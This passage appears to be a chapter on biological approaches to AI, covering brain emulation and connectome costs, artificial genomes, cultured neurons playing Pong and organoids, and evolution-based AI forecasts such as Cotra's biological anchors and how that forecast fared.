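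The case for molecular detail is strongest for processes that last longer than a reflex. A drug can change a person's mood or memory for hours while the wiring stays almost the same, and a model without the relevant receptors could not predict this. Forming a lasting memory also involves changing gene activity and making new proteins. But a modeller might be able to represent a receptor by its type, location and strength of effect, much as Thornburg's model of a bacterium represents proteins by their reaction rates. That would require many measurements, but the modeller would not have to simulate how proteins fold.

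Adding detail without such measurements doesn't help much. The Blue Brain Project built a model of part of a rat's cortex with 4.2 million detailed neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Since no map of the real connections existed, the modellers mostly placed synapses where simulated branches came close together, then removed some to match the average density in real tissue. Critics objected that many different settings could produce the same overall activity, so agreement with experiments did not show that the model worked the same way as the brain.

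In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ calculations per second, depending on how much detail the simulation needs. The two figures differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, or about fifty doublings. At the rate Kurzweil reports for growth in computing per dollar, the most detailed simulation would become affordable about 66 years after the simplest.

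### From a fly to a mouse and a human

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating simple neurons. The computing needs in this table come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). The other figures come from the full report. An exabyte is a billion billion bytes.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
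| Images of the whole brain | 80 terabytes | 1 exabyte | 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes |
| Memory to run a model | fits on one graphics processor | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes |
| Computing speed | one graphics processor | 5 to 10 petaflops | about 10,000 petaflops |

The web summary halves the image figures for the mouse and the human, which is consistent with allowing one byte per point instead of two. It also discloses that Shiu, a co-author of the report, owns shares in Eon. This is relevant to the favourable account of his model, though the experiments that tested the model are public.

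Large computer clusters can already simulate networks with as many neurons as a human brain. Lu and others simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. But they estimated the connections from brain scans that show only millimetre-sized blocks of tissue, so the network is not a copy of any person's brain. The report's estimates also leave out long-term changes in synapses, so a brain emulated on a computer built to those estimates could not form new lasting memories.

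Mapping the brain is much harder. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so imaging one would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years. Finishing in a decade would require some 19,000 microscopes. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, they would cost between about $10 billion and $190 billion before maintenance.

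People must then correct the tracing. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Mammals are harder, and correcting the nearby branches of one large neuron from a mouse's cortex took about 40 hours. A newer AI system, PATHFINDER, reportedly makes this 84 times faster, which would cut the time to about half an hour. Even at that speed, correcting 86 billion such neurons would take around 20 million person-years. Most human neurons are smaller and simpler, but software would clearly still have to do nearly all of the work. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre. It contains about 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked 104 of them when the data were released.

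Better wiring diagrams would not solve the problem that has held up simulation of the worm. Nobody has recorded the activity of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while distinguishing individual cells. In mice the record is about a million neurons out of 70 million, and light scatters too much in brain tissue to reach the deeper ones. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that emulating a mammal's brain will require working out what neurons do from their structure and molecules. The size of a synapse in the mouse's cortex predicts its strength quite well, which is some evidence that this is possible.

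They propose to learn the rules in small animals, by recording a brain's activity and then mapping the wiring and molecules of the same individual. In one such project, researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish for two hours, then set out to map that fish's connections. Expansion microscopy could add data on the molecules. It swells the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can distinguish synapses, and fluorescent labels show which proteins are there. Researchers could then add one kind of molecule at a time to a model and see whether its predictions improve, which could settle part of the dispute with Bray and Jones.

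### Could emulation come first?

The fly connectome came 38 years after the worm's and has about 460 times as many neurons. A human brain has about 620,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. If the number of neurons mapped kept growing at the same average rate, the first human connectome would arrive a little after 2100. This extrapolation is too simple to be a forecast, because automation has made mapping much cheaper and fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so more money could speed up progress considerably. An emulation also needs more than a connectome, and nobody has yet faithfully emulated even the worm's 302 neurons.

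AI already does most of the tracing, and better AI could take over the corrections. Emulation is therefore more likely to follow highly capable AI than to precede it. Even a very capable AI would need microscopes, tissue and recordings from living animals.

Someone who only wants an artificial mind could accept a less faithful copy and fill the gaps in the biological data by training the model until it performs well. Lappalainen's model of the fly's visual system shows that this can work when the wiring is accurate and the task is the one the circuit evolved to do. But the more gaps training fills, the harder it is to tell whether the copied brain contributes anything, as with the worm in the fly's body. The project then becomes another way of training an artificial neural network.

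## Artificial genomes and cultured neurons

Engineers can borrow from biological development without copying any particular brain. Some write software in which a short artificial genome generates a much larger neural network. Others grow living neurons and connect them to a computer.

### Zador's case for innate ability

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory has made an influential case for artificial genomes. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt from the start. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

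Artificial networks, by contrast, usually start with random weights and need a lot of data. Zador mentions a system for answering questions about images that was trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to get that many answers. He thinks children manage with less data because evolution has shaped the brain's initial wiring over many generations, and each individual learns from there. Training an artificial network has to do the work of both evolution and individual learning, so Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would describe it about as well as "supervised learning".

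The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so evolved abilities must be inherited as wiring rules. Zador suspects that this limit, the genomic bottleneck, is useful because a rule short enough to inherit is more likely to work in new situations. He notes that one lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, so human genomes could have been larger. This is weak evidence, because extra DNA often adds little information.

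Zador also made the stronger claim that only a machine built like a brain could match general intelligence, because general intelligence is tied to human capacities. He compared AI to aeroplanes, which outperform birds in many ways but can't dive into water to catch a fish. He wrote that AI could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, and doubted that scaling up existing methods would be enough. Trained language models have since gone far beyond that level without wiring rules taken from the brain. The kind of innate structure Zador proposed is therefore unnecessary for those abilities, though it might still reduce the data needed to learn them.

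### A small network that generates a large one

Zador and his colleagues later turned the idea into an algorithm. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, use two artificial networks. The task network does something useful, such as recognising images, and a much smaller genome network generates its weights. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give every neuron in the task network a short label made of 0s and 1s.
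2. Start the task network with random weights and train it briefly.
3. Train the genome network to predict each weight from the labels of the two neurons it connects.
4. Replace the task network's weights with these predictions.
5. Train the task network briefly again, and repeat steps 3 to 5 many times.

The genome network is too small to store every weight, so only regular patterns remain after step 4. The labels work roughly like the surface proteins that guide real axons to their targets.

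A simple case shows how much this can save. Suppose that each of 1,024 neurons connects to each of 1,024 others, which requires 1,048,576 weights. Ten digits are enough to label every neuron in a layer, so the genome network needs 20 inputs, ten for each neuron in a pair. If it has 30 units in the middle and one output, its size is

(20 × 30 + 30) + (30 + 1) = 661 numbers,

including one adjustable threshold for each unit. That is a compression of almost 1,600 times. Doubling both layers quadruples the number of weights to about 4.2 million but adds only one digit to each label, so the genome network grows to just 721 numbers. The method works only if some set of weights that so small a network can generate happens to be good at the task.

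For simple tasks, a small artificial genome can generate a network that performs well without further training. Shuvaev and colleagues first tested this on handwritten digit recognition, using a network with 636,010 weights and thresholds. Ordinary training brought the network to 98% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. A genome of 1,973 numbers, 322 times smaller than the network, generated one that scored 94% before any training of its own. A genome of 613 numbers still produced 79%.

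The method also worked on harder tasks. With 92-fold compression, a network for sorting small colour photographs into ten categories began at 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after ordinary training. In the video game *BeamRider*, networks generated from genomes about 3,500 times smaller played almost as well from their first game as fully trained networks.

These abilities are innate only in the sense that the final network has not learned them itself. For the digits, Shuvaev and colleagues showed the task network five million images in total, 10,000 in each of 500 rounds. Ordinary training needed about 1.2 million, from about 20 passes through 60,000 images. Each round also wrote what the task network had learned directly into the artificial genome. Natural evolution cannot do this, because changes to an animal's synapses do not rewrite its DNA.

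Good initial weights did not make the networks learn faster either. They improved along the same curve as networks that started with random weights, but from a later point on it. When Shuvaev and colleagues used the genome for digits to initialise a network that had to recognise clothing, the network learned more slowly than one that started with random weights.

Transfer from photographs to house numbers worked better. Starting with either the compressed weights or a full copy of the original weights cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one. When the experimenters transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes and the direct copy after 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights, probably because those layers were specific to the photographs, while the early layers contained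 general visual features.

The best evidence that a bottleneck can improve what a network learns comes from an experiment with a simulated running cheetah. Ordinary training often produced odd solutions, such as the cheetah gliding on its back, but the compressed networks made it run normally. They also adapted faster when the experimenters increased gravity by 50%. But the compression was only 4.9-fold, and the experiment is far from showing that genomes produce generally better minds.

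### Networks that grow from a single unit

The genome network assigns all the weights at once, whereas an embryo grows gradually. Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023) added gradual growth in *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*. Their network can start as a single unit, whose state is a short list of numbers. In each cycle, units exchange information with the units they connect to and update their states. A small program, identical in every unit, then determines which ones divide. A new unit connects to its parent and the parent's neighbours, and another part of the program sets each connection's strength from the states of the two units it joins.

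Najarro and colleagues searched for a good program by trying many variants, scoring the networks the variants grew, and using the scores to choose the next variants. A program of 162 numbers grew a network of 10 units and 33 connections that balanced a pole on a moving cart perfectly in 100 trials. A program of 868 numbers grew a network of 16 units and 78 connections to land a simulated spacecraft. This network averaged 116 points, below the 200 that count as solving the task.

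Both programs were several times larger than the list of weights they produced, which is the opposite of a genomic bottleneck. A program of fixed size could in principle grow a network of any size, so for larger networks it should be smaller than the list of weights. But growing a network for longer did not always improve its performance. In another version of the spacecraft task, the average score fell from 130 with 37 units to 110 with 77.

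Later work has added more biology. In *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (2024), spontaneous activity shapes the network before the task begins, much as retinal waves shape the visual system before an animal's eyes open, and experience continues to change the network afterwards. *Structure as Computation* (2026) simulates growth from one stem cell using rules based on gene activity in the mouse cortex. It produces 5,000 cells, but only 85 become mature neurons. The resulting network still learns its tasks through ordinary training.

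More biological detail has not reliably improved performance. In *The Cost of Becoming* (2026), evolved robots that developed over time had a median final score of 1.475, against 1.610 for robots whose designs the genome specified directly, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Development produced more varied robots, but small changes to the genome were less likely to produce small changes in the result. This artificial development therefore seems to lack one of the most useful features of natural development, its tolerance of most mutations.

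### Where the methods help, and why large AI systems do without them

The clearest gains are in reducing the number of parameters a system has to learn or inherit. Hamidi and colleagues trained networks to read a stream of 0s and 1s and report, for instance, whether the last N digits contained an odd number of 1s. Each time N increased by one, they added an identical copy of a module of 20 to 80 neurons, but the network had to learn the connections from one module to the next.

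With modules of 80 neurons, reaching N = 40 takes 39 modules, with 38 × 80 × 80 = 243,200 weights between them. A genome network that generated these weights stayed almost the same size as N increased. With smaller modules, the networks it generated also withstood random changes to their weights better. But ordinary training could solve the same tasks and was less sensitive to the random numbers it started from.

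A genome can also specify how a network learns instead of its initial weights. In *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2021), each connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. Giving every connection its own rule takes four numbers per connection, or 40,000 for the connections between two layers of 100 neurons each. Wang and colleagues attached the numbers to neurons instead, which reduces the total to 800. Their system inherited about 1,300 numbers and did better in difficult random mazes than a more conventional memory network that inherited more than 20,000.

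In *Model Connectomes*, Kotar and Tuckute (2025) ran a larger test with language models. They trained a model with 124 million weights on a large body of text, deleted the weakest fifth of its connections and set the rest to plus or minus the same value. After six generations, about a quarter of the connections remained. A new model inherited this wiring and trained on 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), roughly as much language as a child encounters by the age of ten. It predicted text better than an ordinary model trained on the same amount, while a model with equally sparse random wiring did worse than both.

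In a further test, a model cut from 417 million weights to 109 million matched an ordinary model of 124 million weights that had trained on 40 times as much text. This supports Zador's idea that inherited structure can reduce the data an individual needs. The inherited wiring does not reduce the total data needed, because Kotar and Tuckute obtained it by training earlier generations on the larger body of text. Their wiring diagram takes roughly one bit for each original weight, about 16 million bytes for the smaller model, and grows in proportion to the network's size.

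The developers of the largest AI systems have little reason to adopt such methods yet. They can already pass on everything a trained model has learned by copying its weights. Finding an artificial genome usually requires training a full-sized network, so the method does not avoid the main expense. Growth programs are also hard to search for. None of these experiments used more than 417 million weights, a small fraction of a leading model's size, and Shuvaev and colleagues did not try to match the best available systems. In a press release by Diamond for Cold Spring Harbor, Shuvaev suggests a more practical use, storing a compressed language model on a phone and unfolding it one layer at a time.

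### Cultured neurons that play Pong

Growing real neurons avoids having to write a developmental program. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected cultures of brain cells to a simplified version of the video game *Pong*, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. The neurons, some taken from mouse embryos and others grown from human stem cells, were on chips covered with electrodes. Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong* gives the number of cells as 800,000.

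The system, called DishBrain, used eight electrodes to convey the ball's position. The choice of electrode represented the ball's height, and the pulse rate represented its distance. Activity in some parts of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down.

The neurons had no built-in reason to hit the ball, so Kagan and colleagues supplied one. A hit triggered a brief, regular stimulus across all the electrodes, while a miss triggered four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, after which the ball set off in a random direction. The experimenters based this feedback on the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to reduce the difference between what they predict and what they sense. If the theory is right, the neurons should change their activity to avoid the unpredictable stimulation.

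Kagan and colleagues ran 399 sessions and compared the first five minutes of play with the last fifteen. In 239 sessions, neurons played with full information about the ball. The controls were 80 sessions with no cells on the chip, 42 in which living cultures moved the paddle without any information about the ball, and 38 in which random noise moved it. Only the neurons that received information improved. Human cultures began worse than the chips without cells but ended better than every control, and slightly better than the mouse cultures.

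The measure of success was the average number of hits per miss. The improvement was statistically significant but modest, and the cultures still missed often. The 239 sessions came from only 20 cultures, so they provide less evidence than sessions from 239 separate cultures would. An artificial network had learned to beat people at *Pong* almost nine years earlier.

Further experiments showed that learning depended on the feedback. This fits the free energy principle, but a simpler explanation may be that long bursts of irregular stimulation disrupted patterns of activity that led to misses, while patterns that led to hits more often survived. Either way, the neurons adapted to the consequences of their activity, which is a basic form of learning.

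The word "sentience" in the title caused more controversy than the result. Kagan and colleagues defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Most people use the word for the capacity to feel, which the experiment did not test. A thermostat that learns a household's routine might satisfy the published definition, although nobody would think it could feel pain. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty neuroscientists objected to the claims of intelligence and sentience and described a widespread negative reaction among scientists. In reply, Kagan's team agreed that accurate communication matters and called for standard definitions. Kagan had already told Scientific American that the neurons showed no signs of consciousness. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre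 called their behaviour "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

### Neuron-based computers and brain organoids

Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind DishBrain, began selling a computer containing human neurons in 2025. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, gives researchers remote access to living neural tissue. But getting useful work out of such tissue is still difficult, partly because nobody knows the best way to send it information.

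*Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026) addressed this by testing 1,296 combinations of settings for the electrical signals. The task was to follow a smell in a simulated world, and the researchers reduced the smell to three possible signals, one for left, one for ahead, and one for right or behind. They kept it this simple to separate the problem of communicating with neurons from the problem of interpreting a complicated world. Conventional AI agents can do the task well, so their performance is the current benchmark for the neurons.

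The cells in DishBrain grew in a thin layer, whereas brain organoids are three-dimensional clusters of neural tissue. Human stem cells organise themselves into these clusters, which reproduce some features of early brain development. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* describes the state of the field as of a meeting in November 2025. The largest organoids contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain. It would take at least 43,000 of these organoids to match the number of neurons in a human brain, and separate organoids would still lack a brain's connections.

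Organoids usually stop growing at a few millimetres, mainly because they have no blood vessels and must rely on oxygen and nutrients diffusing in from the surface. Researchers are trying to add vessels. They can also join organoids that resemble different brain regions into "assembloids", in which signals pass from one part to the next. Most assembloids combine only two to four types of organoid.

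Time is less of a limit, since researchers have kept organoids alive for nearly two years. But an organoid in a dish has no eyes, ears or muscles, so it can't learn about the world as a growing child does. It also lacks the connections between thalamus and cortex that many scientists think mammals need for consciousness. Participants at Asilomar therefore considered sentience unlikely in current organoids. They still recommended monitoring, because nobody has a reliable test for sentience and bees, which have about as many neurons as these organoids, may be sentient.

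### Growth without simulation

DishBrain is a small but direct counterexample to the claim that people must simulate development to make something that learns, because its cells folded their own proteins and grew their own axons. It does not refute Myers, who was talking about a brain built in software.

Cultured neurons wire themselves, so experimenters can't specify the wiring they want and have to find out by trial and error which signals the tissue responds to. They also can't copy a trained culture exactly, as developers can with an artificial network, and the culture will eventually die. Biologists may discover a lot about learning from cultured neurons, but these disadvantages make the cultures an unlikely route to a rapid increase in machine intelligence.

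Organoids also show how much development depends on factors other than DNA. Their cells contain a complete human genome, yet they do not form a human brain in a dish. Surgeons have transplanted organoids into the brains of rodents, where blood vessels can support more growth and the animal's neurons can supply input. Some of the human neurons then respond to what the animal senses.

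## Forecasts of AI based on the genome and evolution

People have also used biology to estimate how hard it is to build a mind by any method. The simplest argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without a plan, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too.

Chalmers gives this argument two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, people can produce AI before long (within centuries). He allows that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to repeat, and says only that the argument makes an initial case. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued similarly in 1976 that birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible before people built aircraft.

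Evolution produced intelligence, which is good evidence that it can arise without a designer. How soon people will build it depends on how hard the problem is, and evolution's success is a poor guide to that difficulty.

### Observer selection

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare two possibilities. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In both cases, all evolved beings who can think about the question live on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that evolution produced us doesn't by itself show that it was easy.

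Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up and learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who exists. After heads you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, and after tails the chance was one in a hundred, so learning that you are in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours possibilities with more people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, so the two factors cancel and the final odds are even.

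The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because the universe would then contain far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that it would do so even if all the other evidence made rare intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable. But a principle that can outweigh almost any observation is an uncomfortable basis for a forecast. People who reject the assumption need evidence other than what observers would be certain to find however rarely intelligence evolves.

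### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

Observers are certain to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but they are not guaranteed to find clever animals in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. Without any training, one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number.

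These cases make it unlikely that evolving memory, learning and tool use from a simple nervous system takes extraordinary luck. They are less informative about the steps before and after. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so the evolution of neurons could have been a lucky accident. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that would never scale up to human abilities. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once on Earth. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following.

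The timing of evolution provides separate evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about four billion years to appear on Earth, which will be habitable for perhaps five and a half billion years in total. The time intelligence usually takes to evolve does not depend on the lifetime of a star, so the two would be similar only by coincidence. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, it would probably have appeared here sooner. Carter concluded that it usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable, and that we are among the rare exceptions.

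The same reasoning limits how many lucky steps there were. Call a step hard if it would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps, one after another, within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. If Earth has used 4.4 of its 5.5 billion habitable years, then among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share that get there as early as we did is

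(4.4 ÷ 5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ.

That probability is 51% for three hard steps, 21% for seven, and about one in five billion for a hundred. So there were probably no more than a handful of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

If the origin of life or of complex cells was very unlikely, that does not make software harder to write. Only luck in the evolution of brains would suggest that AI is hard, and the existence of other clever animals and the timing of evolution are both evidence against a large amount of such luck. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observer selection weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it.

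### Baum's search argument

Even if evolution didn't depend on extraordinary luck, it needed a great many attempts. Eric Baum, a physicist turned computer scientist, made this central to his 2004 book *What Is Thought?* He agreed that the genome is a compact program for a mind and estimated its effective content at about 10 million bytes, or 80 million bits, but he argued that finding a short program can take an immense search.

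Trying every possible program of n bits takes 2ⁿ attempts. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes Baum's very rough estimate that evolution went through 10³⁵ creatures on the way to humans. That would be enough to try every program of about 115 bits, which is nowhere near 80 million. Evolution must therefore have searched far more efficiently. Baum imagined a method that finds the best n-bit program after n⁴ attempts. For the genome, it would need

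(8 × 10⁷)⁴ ≈ 4 × 10³¹ attempts,

which 10³⁵ creatures could cover.

Part of the efficiency comes from hill climbing, which means keeping a design that works and testing small changes to it. Baum thought evolution had also become better at searching. Some genes switch on the growth of a whole structure, such as an eye, so a mutation can move or repeat a working part instead of scrambling it. For example, a single mutation can give a fly an extra pair of wings.

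In *Project to Build Programs that Understand* (2008), Baum called attempts to simulate evolution "hopeless". He cited an estimate of 10⁴⁴ creatures, a billion times his earlier figure, each of which had tested its genome by living in the real world. He also thought people could not hand-code a program that understands, because finding the most compact program that fits a set of examples is NP-hard. This second argument is weak because NP-hardness, like the hardness proofs for protein folding, concerns methods that must work in every case.

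Baum was right that a program's length does not show how hard it is to find, which seriously weakens the argument that AI must be close because the genome is small. But engineers can accept a program thousands of times longer than the genome if it is easier to find, as they do when they train large neural networks. Training also gets more information from each attempt than evolution does. An animal's death shows that something went wrong without identifying the gene responsible, whereas the standard training method calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, for billions of weights at once.

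Baum's answer was that compactness lets a program deal with new situations, and that a program with too much room will memorise its examples instead. Large networks do memorise a lot, but they also handle new cases, as the Claude models did with proteins that became public only after their training. Extreme compactness is therefore evidently not required.

In *Eric Baum* (2009), the physicist Steve Hsu drew a more practical lesson from the book. He complained that most forecasts consider the computing needed to run a brain but ignore the computing needed to evolve one. He thought the best hope was to "cheat" by using what nature had already found, by which he meant brain emulation. Training on human writing also uses what nature found, because evolved brains produced the text.

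### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used such comparisons to estimate when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020.

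Since nobody knew the requirement, Cotra used six biological comparisons, or anchors, and weighted each one. The research group Epoch AI lists the results in a guide to her report. An operation here is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication.

| Anchor | Basis | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with a brain's processing power | 10³² | 15% |
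| Neural network, medium horizon | The same | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are far too low.

The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It is about a second for a model that predicts the next word of a text, but may be years for one that runs a company.

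For the genome anchor, Cotra assumed that the model does about as much computation per second as a human brain but has only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes. The calculation has the form

operations = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples,

where the number of examples depends on the number of parameters. Some round figures show roughly where the result comes from. Take 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain, about three years (10⁸ seconds) per example, and one example for each of 775 million parameters. The total is about 8 × 10³¹. Cotra's median is somewhat higher, at 10³³, partly because existing networks did not resemble genomes and had not produced transformative AI.

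This anchor resembles evolution because its training examples are long, and evolution tests a genome over an animal's whole life. The parameters correspond to genes, and each example to a lifetime. But Cotra assumed that engineers could use machine learning's more informative training methods, so this anchor requires 100 million times less computation than evolution.

The evolution anchor has a simpler formula. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, give its inputs. Neurons have existed for about a billion years, which Cotra rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed an average of 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each doing about as much computation as a nematode worm, or 10⁴ operations per second:

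10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ operations.

Cotra's estimate allows about 33 operations per second for each of the 302 neurons in the nematode *C. elegans*. Shulman and Bostrom had estimated the same total in 2012 by assuming that 10²⁵ neurons existed at any time and that each performed 1,000 operations per second. Over a billion years, that gives 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations, about 3,000 times Cotra's figure. They also thought engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as selection for resistance to parasites, but could not say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵.

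Both anchors far exceed the computation used to train recent models. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations in 2020, and training Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022. Outside estimates for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, are a little over 10²⁶. The genome anchor is about ten million times larger than that, and the evolution anchor is about a million billion times larger.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Cotra's figures assume the algorithms of 2020, and later algorithms need fewer operations to get the same result. If efficiency tripled every year, as later measurements suggest, 10²⁶ operations in 2025 were equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁸ in 2020. This is close to the lifetime anchor but about 40,000 times below the genome anchor. If models of roughly this scale prove transformative, both the genome and the evolution anchors were much too high.

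### Do biological quantities constrain a machine?

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in 2021. He argued that a brain and an AI use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no evidence of the amount the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that AI would arrive when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected researchers to discover new methods that would make calculations based on the old ones irrelevant.

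Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the dispute in *Bio Anchors*. He reports that Yudkowsky reluctantly offered a biological comparison, in which training would need an amount of computation between that of a human childhood and that of all of evolution. By Cotra's figures, those two amounts differ by a factor of 10¹³, so the range is consistent with almost any date.

Cotra's defenders reply that the anchors can still be useful as limits, as in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If engineers could reproduce evolution's search with 10⁴¹ operations, the most efficient way to make a mind needs no more than that, however different the machine's design. Yudkowsky's objection does not affect this reasoning, because a better design would only lower the requirement. But the objection does rule out using the lifetime anchor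 as a minimum, since a machine might learn more efficiently than a child.

But the upper limit may be too low, because Cotra counted only the computation in nervous systems and left out the environment animals live in. Ahuja and Schmidt collect several estimates of the computation needed to simulate one. Nuño Sempere's estimates run from 5 × 10²⁷ to at least 4 × 10²⁹ operations, and the lower figures would hardly change the total. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would raise the total to about 10⁶⁰. Nobody knows how simple an environment could be and still produce intelligence, though it seems unlikely that every molecule matters.

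Observer selection is a deeper problem for the limit. If intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a million, engineers who repeated Earth's history once would almost certainly fail, and they would need about a million attempts to have a good chance. Ege Erdil suggests a correction of up to a factor of a million, which would raise the anchor to as much as 10⁴⁷. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had the opposite worry and thought evolution so inefficient that the anchor deserved a weight of only 3%.

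The number of animals is also an odd measure of difficulty. Nearly all of the 10⁴¹ operations took place in nematodes, and most of those worms were not our ancestors. A thousand times as many worms would have made the evolution anchor a thousand times higher without making it any harder to build a machine that reasons.

### How the forecast turned out

Cotra (2022) reports that she originally estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050, but had since moved the 50% date to 2040. By February 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the dates under discussion had moved to between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seemed plausible.

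Alexander traces most of the error to Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. She was close on how fast developers' spending would grow and computing prices would fall. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient each year. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than this, because researchers could not work on it as directly as on a fixed test. It was faster, probably because image recognition was an easier problem on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements.

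Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the warning and pointed out that a complicated model like hers can depend on one or two guesses.

Together, the inputs implied that the computation available to a developer, adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold each year, but the measured growth is 10.7-fold.

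Starting from GPT-3's 10²³ operations in 2020, training runs would reach the genome anchor in 2038 at the slower rate and about 2030 at the faster one. They would reach the evolution anchor in 2052 and about 2038, respectively. These dates are illustrative, because neither rate can continue indefinitely. Cotra limited spending on a training run to 1% of the largest economy's output and assumed that computing would eventually stop getting cheaper. But a fuller calculation gives a similar result. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

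Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would arrive before the 2050s has held up better than Cotra's date, though partly for a reason he did not emphasise. He had argued that either existing methods would work quickly or researchers would find better ones. Alexander thinks existing methods worked quickly and no revolutionary replacement has appeared. He considers the largest change since 2020, letting models reason for longer before they answer, too small to count as revolutionary. Cotra's central assumption, that more computation would steadily produce more capable AI, has so far been correct.

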